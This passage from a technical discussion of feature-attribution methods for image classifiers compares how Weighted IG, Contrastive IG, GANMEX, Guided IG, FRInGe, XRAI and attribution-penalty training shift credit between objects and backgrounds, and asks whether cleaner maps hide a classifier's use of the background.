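If the baselines instead keep the bird and differ only in the background, the bird gets zero attribution and the background's attributions add up to the average of $A - B$. This map is useful once the swaps have shown that the background matters, because it divides the measured effect among the leaves, the branch and the sky. The division still depends on gradients from blended images, so if the branch gets most of the attribution, the next test is to replace only the branch.

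## Methods that move credit back to the object, and what they assume

Swapping backgrounds can show whether a classifier uses them, but someone has to repeat the swap for every photograph, and it doesn't improve the map. Many researchers have therefore tried to make the method's maps highlight the object. They weight or replace the baselines, change the path from baseline to image, give credit to regions instead of pixels, or retrain the classifier. Each change assumes something about what a good explanation looks like, and that assumption affects how much credit goes to a background that the classifier really uses.

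### Weighting the baselines

EG gives every baseline the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, argue that some baselines suit a given photograph much better than others, so they weight them:

1. Compute a separate IG map from each of five to ten baselines.
2. For each map, mask the highest-ranked pixels and find the number $D_k$ that halves the class score.
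3. Give baseline $k$ a weight $w_k$ proportional to $1/D_k$, with all the weights adding up to 1.
4. Average the maps with these weights:

$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(k)}\big).$$

Suppose halving the goldfinch score requires masking 2,000 pixels using the fireboat's map but only 500 using the trombone's. The fireboat's map then gets a weight of 0.2 and the trombone's gets 0.8. If the greenery's attribution is 5 logits in the fireboat's map and 1 in the trombone's, it is 3 under EG and 1.8 under the weighted average.

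Completeness still holds, with the weighted average of the baseline scores as the reference. But the weights differ between photographs, so two maps no longer share a reference. The weights also depend on the classifier, so the method loses linearity.

On a ResNet-50, weighting lowered the deletion score from 0.045 to 0.029 and raised the overlap with the object from 0.39 to 0.45. Overlap is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall on the object, averaged over cut-offs up to the object's size. Five other networks also showed gains. The deletion score improves partly by design, because the method gives more weight to maps whose top pixels lower the score quickly. The overlap is stronger evidence, since the weights don't use the object's outline. With so few baselines, though, some of the gain could come from less sampling noise, so an EG map with several hundred draws would have been a useful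 comparison. Tran and colleagues prove that their method has a lower variance than EG, but the proof assumes that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that baseline's attributions, which the masking step doesn't guarantee.

The method also assumes that masking a pixel removes its information, so the colour of the mask matters, as it did in the removal tests.

### Baselines from a rival class

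For a tissue slide with a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* draws its opposite-class baselines from patches of 30 slides without one. It also replaces the class score in the IG formula by a squared distance between logits:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big\|f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - f(x')\big\|_2^2}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $f$ is now the list of all the logits and $x$ holds features of the patches instead of pixels. The attributions add up to the squared distance between the input's logits and the baseline's, which can't be negative. With a single logit, a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 both give a total of 4. The method therefore gives up completeness for the class score, and with it the difference between evidence for a tumour and evidence against one.

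*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* tests its maps by starting with healthy patches and swapping in patches from the tumour slide in order of attribution. A map scores higher if the classifier recognises the tumour sooner. On slides of lymph nodes, the paper's method scored 0.950 with one classifier, against 0.891 for EG. Both methods used the same opposite-class baselines, so this gap measures the effect of the squared distance. Plain gradients, which need no baseline, scored 0.893, so the opposite-class baselines gave EG no visible advantage on this test.

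A real image of a rival class has its own background, which can earn credit for irrelevant differences. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, generate a rival image that stays close to the original. Ideally, the baseline for input $x$ and rival class $t$ is

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\big(\|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $R$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $S_t$ is the classifier's probability for the rival class. A generative adversarial network (GAN) approximates this. It trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In GANMEX, the classifier under study also takes part in the training, by supplying $S_t$, and a similarity penalty keeps the generated image close to the original.

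The classifier needs to be part of the training for the maps to depend on its weights. When Shih and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier being explained, the maps changed if that classifier had been used in training, but hardly changed if a separately trained class network had been used instead.

They tested GANMEX on BAM, the collection of objects pasted onto scenes, and treated every combination of object and scene as a class of its own. Two classes can therefore share a scene and differ in the object, or share an object and differ in the scene. The table gives the average size of the attributions per pixel in the shared part, divided by the average in the part that differs, so lower is better:

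| What differs | IG, zero baseline | IG, nearest rival training image | IG, GANMEX | EG, rival-class baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.459 | 0.610 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.027 | 1.074 |

When the objects differ, GANMEX assigns less credit to the shared background than EG does, but the background may still get most of it. If the object covered a fifth of the image, the background would get about 65% of the credit with GANMEX and 71% with EG.

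The scene row shows the opposite error. Only the scene can distinguish these classes, yet every method gives more attribution per pixel to the shared object than to the scene, and more than twice as much with a zero baseline. An evaluation with object masks would score this as a success.

The similarity penalty may favour objects as well. Suppose the bird covers 20% of the picture, the greenery covers 80%, and changing either one by the same amount per pixel would turn the prediction into the rival class. Changing the greenery then incurs four times the penalty, so the generator should learn to change the bird. The greenery matches the baseline and gets no credit, even though the classifier would have responded to a change there too.

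GANMEX also loses the general comparison with the training set, since it explains only why the image belongs to one class rather than another. Shih and colleagues leave open how to explain a class without choosing another to compare it with, and how to generate good baselines when there are very many classes.

### Changing the path

Guided IG keeps the baseline but changes the order in which the pixels move. Kapishnikov and colleagues start at the baseline and compute the slope for every pixel. They move only the pixels whose slopes are smallest in absolute value (10% of the pixels in their experiments) towards their values in the photograph. Then they recompute the slopes and repeat until every pixel has reached its photograph value. A pixel's attribution is the sum of its movements, each multiplied by its slope at the time.

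This assumes that a pixel with a small slope is unimportant. Let the score be

$$f(o, b) = o + 0.5b + ob,$$

with a photograph at $(1, 1)$ and a baseline at $(0, 0)$. The bird $o$ and the greenery $b$ contribute separately and also reinforce each other. IG splits the joint part equally, so the bird gets 1.5 and the greenery gets 1. At the baseline, the greenery has the smaller slope (0.5 against 1), so Guided IG moves it first and gives it 0.5. The bird moves when the greenery is already in place, so it gets 2, including all of the joint part. But removing the greenery from the finished photograph would lower the score by 1.5, three times its attribution.

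Guided IG keeps completeness and the dummy property. It doesn't keep linearity, because the path depends on the classifier. If linearity held, adding $b$ to the score above would raise the greenery's attribution by 1. But adding $b$ makes the path change the bird first, and the greenery's attribution rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with human annotations of the objects by measuring the chance that a random object pixel ranks above a random background pixel. For Inception v2 and a black baseline, this chance rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712 with Guided IG. On retina scans, however, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector. They raised it to 0.863 by making the path return to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points, called anchors. More anchors keep the blended images closer to IG's but also bring back some of the noise.

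Another test used closed loops, which start and end at the same image, so the right attribution is arguably zero everywhere. Guided IG had about a quarter of IG's squared error. Its design partly explains this result too, because it changes pixels while their slopes are small, which keeps attributions small.

Adversarial gradient integration (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) needs no baseline. As *FRInGe* describes it, the method adds up gradients along an adversarial path, which follows the steepest directions in the space of images. The path can lead to an image that looks almost the same as the photograph but that the network assigns to another class. The attributions then explain how that small alteration changes the score, whereas EG compares the photograph with the training set. If changing the leaves easily misleads the classifier, the leaves may well get credit.

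FRInGe itself chooses its reference among the classifier's outputs instead of among images. The reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. From the photograph's predicted probabilities $p$ to this uniform list $q$, the path follows

$$\sqrt{p(\alpha)} = \frac{\sin\big((1-\alpha)\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}\,\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\sqrt{q}, \qquad \cos\theta = \sum_c \sqrt{p_c\,q_c}.$$

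Square roots of probabilities lie on a sphere, and this path is the shortest one along its surface. With two classes and a prediction of 100% to 0%, the halfway point is about 85% to 15%.

The method then changes the photograph in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow this route. It limits how much the pixels and the predictions can change in each step, and adds two terms that favour smooth changes to the image. Finally, it multiplies each pixel's changes by the slopes of the class logit and adds up the products.

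Completeness holds only relative to the image that the path reaches, and the model may still favour some classes for that image. On ResNet-50, the attributions' sum missed the required total by 42% on average. Because the final image isn't chosen in advance, it is harder to say what the photograph is being compared with. An explanation for ResNet-152 took over five minutes, compared with 15 seconds for IG with 300 steps.

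*FRInGe* compares all these paths with EG in insertion and deletion tests that use blurred replacements:

| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | VGG-19, insertion | VGG-19, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG | 0.482 | 0.205 | 0.423 | 0.165 |
| Guided IG | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.148 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.423 | 0.257 | 0.448 | 0.192 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.503 | 0.119 |
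| FRInGe without smoothness terms | 0.403 | 0.261 | 0.382 | 0.204 |

FRInGe beat EG on both scores for all six networks in the paper, but did worse than EG on all of them without the smoothness terms. So the gain depends on the assumption that smooth changes are better, and the geometry of probabilities isn't enough by itself. Smooth changes may also have an advantage in a test with blurred replacements.

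Adversarial gradient integration had lower insertion scores than EG on five of the six networks, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it had higher scores on both networks they tested. EG used 128 gradient computations per map here instead of 20, which may explain part of the disagreement. These scores don't measure how much credit lies on the object.

### Giving credit to regions

In the XRAI paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues leave the attributions alone and change how they are added up. XRAI works in four steps:

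1. Compute IG maps with a black and a white baseline.
2. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour, six times over, from fine to coarse.
3. Pick the segment with the highest sum of attributions per unit of area.
4. Add it to the selected area, and repeat with the remaining segments until they cover the image.

The order of selection ranks the regions. In a photograph with two goldfinches, the highest-ranked 3% of the image area contained one bird, and the highest-ranked 10% contained both.

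Within a segment, noise with mixed signs partly cancels, as in the regional sums described earlier. Signs also help separate competing objects. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the attributions for "cat" summed to a positive value around the cat and a negative value around the dog, even though both areas contained pixels with positive and negative attributions.

On ImageNet photographs with object masks, XRAI ranked a random object pixel above a random background pixel 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the IG maps it started from. Using regions and using a guided path can correct some of the same errors. With XRAI's regions and a black baseline, replacing the straight path with Guided IG's path raised a similar measure from 0.765 to 0.829 for Inception v2. With two random baselines, both paths reached 0.843.

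XRAI assumes that segments of similar colour are the right units of credit. A pixel that the classifier ignores still gets the rank of its segment, so the dummy property no longer holds for single pixels. Real but opposing effects within a segment can also cancel out. The neat outlines in XRAI's maps are weak evidence of accuracy, because they come from the segmentation and would appear even with random attributions.

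Completeness fixes only the total credit for the whole image. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that it also makes the background's total close to zero if changing the background doesn't change the prediction. But in the earlier example with a ceiling, IG from black gave the greenery a third of the credit, although deleting the greenery changed nothing. That credit is all positive, so summing it over a region doesn't cancel it.

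### Training a classifier to have different maps

Erion and colleagues change the classifier instead of the method. They train it to minimise the usual loss plus their penalty on differences between neighbouring attributions:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_{\text{images}}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\big|\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}\big|\Big),$$

where $\phi_{i,j}$ is the EG attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

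On CIFAR-10, the maps became smoother and looked more centred on the objects. This impression rests on five randomly selected test images that both the penalised and the ordinary network classified correctly. The penalised networks were also more accurate on images with random noise, with more than double the accuracy of the ordinary networks at high noise levels. A penalty on plain gradients did not produce this improvement.

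The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.93 to 0.85, more than doubling the error rate. Erion and colleagues had allowed accuracy to drop by up to 10% when they chose $\lambda$. With a limit of 1%, the penalty made the networks only modestly more robust.

The penalty is the same for a square patch of uniform attribution whether the patch is on a bird or a lawn, and it is zero for a uniform map, because it doesn't depend on where the object is. Attributions can therefore become smoother without the model relying less on the background, and the CIFAR-10 comparison of maps and noise doesn't test whether that reliance fell.

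A more direct approach would be to mark the background in every training image and penalise any attribution there. Erion and colleagues credit Ross and colleagues with the first penalty of this type, which uses plain gradients and requires someone to mark the features that shouldn't matter. They also cite a later study that combined this penalty with human feedback and improved performance on new data and users' trust.

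Even a perfect score on such a penalty doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the background. Suppose that every training photograph shows either a goldfinch in greenery, $(1, 1)$, or neither, $(0, 0)$, and that training produces the score

$$f(o, b) = o - (o - b)^2.$$

Every blend of these photographs contains equal amounts of bird and greenery. The slope for the greenery is $2(o - b)$, which is zero on all of them, so EG gives the greenery no credit in any training photograph. The plain gradient for the greenery is also zero there. But a goldfinch without greenery scores 0, the same as a picture with neither, so this classifier can't recognise the bird away from greenery. The score $f = o$, which ignores the greenery, would fit the training data and satisfy the penalty equally well.

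Photographs of birds on other backgrounds would distinguish them. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds, and it learned to rely less on backgrounds even though the training did not penalize its attributions.

### When a cleaner map hides the background

The main objection to all these remedies is that a method tuned to highlight objects can hide a classifier's use of the background. Like the edge detector on the altered digits, such a method could score well against a mask and still miss what the network relies on.

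Kapishnikov and colleagues don't want to hide backgrounds. Their XRAI paper gives the example of a husky in the snow, and says it is valuable to discover that the snow matters too. XRAI ranks every region of the image without trying to detect objects, so the snow will rank high if its IG attributions add up to a large positive number.

Another reply is that many of these methods take their guidance from the classifier. Weighted IG favours maps whose top pixels quickly lower the score, so for a network that relied on leaves, it should favour maps that highlight leaves. Kapishnikov and colleagues also evaluated Guided IG without human annotations, by revealing the top-ranked regions first and recording how soon the network's confidence recovered. For Inception v2, this measure rose from 0.499 with IG to 0.551 with Guided IG using 40 anchors.

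This is a fair point, and better evidence than overlap with a mask. But if a network mostly uses the objects in the test photographs, a method biased towards objects will also do well on this measure. Guidance from the classifier can still mislead, as when Guided IG gave all the joint credit to the bird.

GANMEX can be defended differently because it explains only the choice between two classes. If goldfinches and the rival species both live among leaves, the leaves don't explain that choice and should get no credit. To learn whether the network uses leaves, one would have to choose a rival that lives somewhere else. Users may mistake such a map for a general account of what the network uses. Shih and colleagues come close to this mistake when they compare maps for apples and oranges. They count highlighted backgrounds as errors because a reasonable classifier should use the fruit's colour,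 but the comparison doesn't show that theirs does.

Erion and colleagues criticise methods that smooth maps afterwards, because the result may not be faithful to the original model. They can fairly say that they don't retouch their own maps, which are ordinary EG maps of a different classifier. But an unretouched map can still fail to show that the classifier depends on the background, as in the example with the greenery.

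Of the experiments described here, only the test of GANMEX on BAM includes a classifier that has to use the background. GANMEX did slightly better than EG on that classifier, so the lower credit it gave the background in the other half of the test doesn't seem to result from a failure to credit scenes at all. The evaluations of Weighted IG, Contrastive IG, Guided IG, FRInGe and XRAI don't include a network known to rely on the background.

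Yang and Kim's original pair of networks would be a good test of all of these methods. For a picture of a dog in a forest, a good method should highlight mostly the dog for the object network and mostly the forest for the scene network. A method that is merely biased towards objects would highlight the dog for both.
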